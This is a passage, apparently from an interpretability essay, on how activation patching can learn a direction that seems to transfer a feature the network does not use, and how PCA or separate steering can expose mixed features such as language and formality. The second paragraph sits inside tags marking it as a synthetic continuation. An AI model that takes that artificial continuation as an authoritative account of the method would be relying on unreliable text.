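The patch changes the second coordinate and therefore the output, so it appears to have transferred the animal's identity. But the network was using neither coordinate to tell cats from dogs. A method that learns a direction by making patching succeed could return this v. PCA would instead return (1, 0), because the second coordinate has no variance, and patching that direction would correctly leave the output unchanged.

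PCA offers no such protection when the mixed features both vary. In the earlier example, a researcher could detect the formality by rating the steered answers for qualities besides language, but only if formality is one of them. The researcher could also steer along the Chinese and formality directions separately and compare the results, but this requires already knowing both directions.
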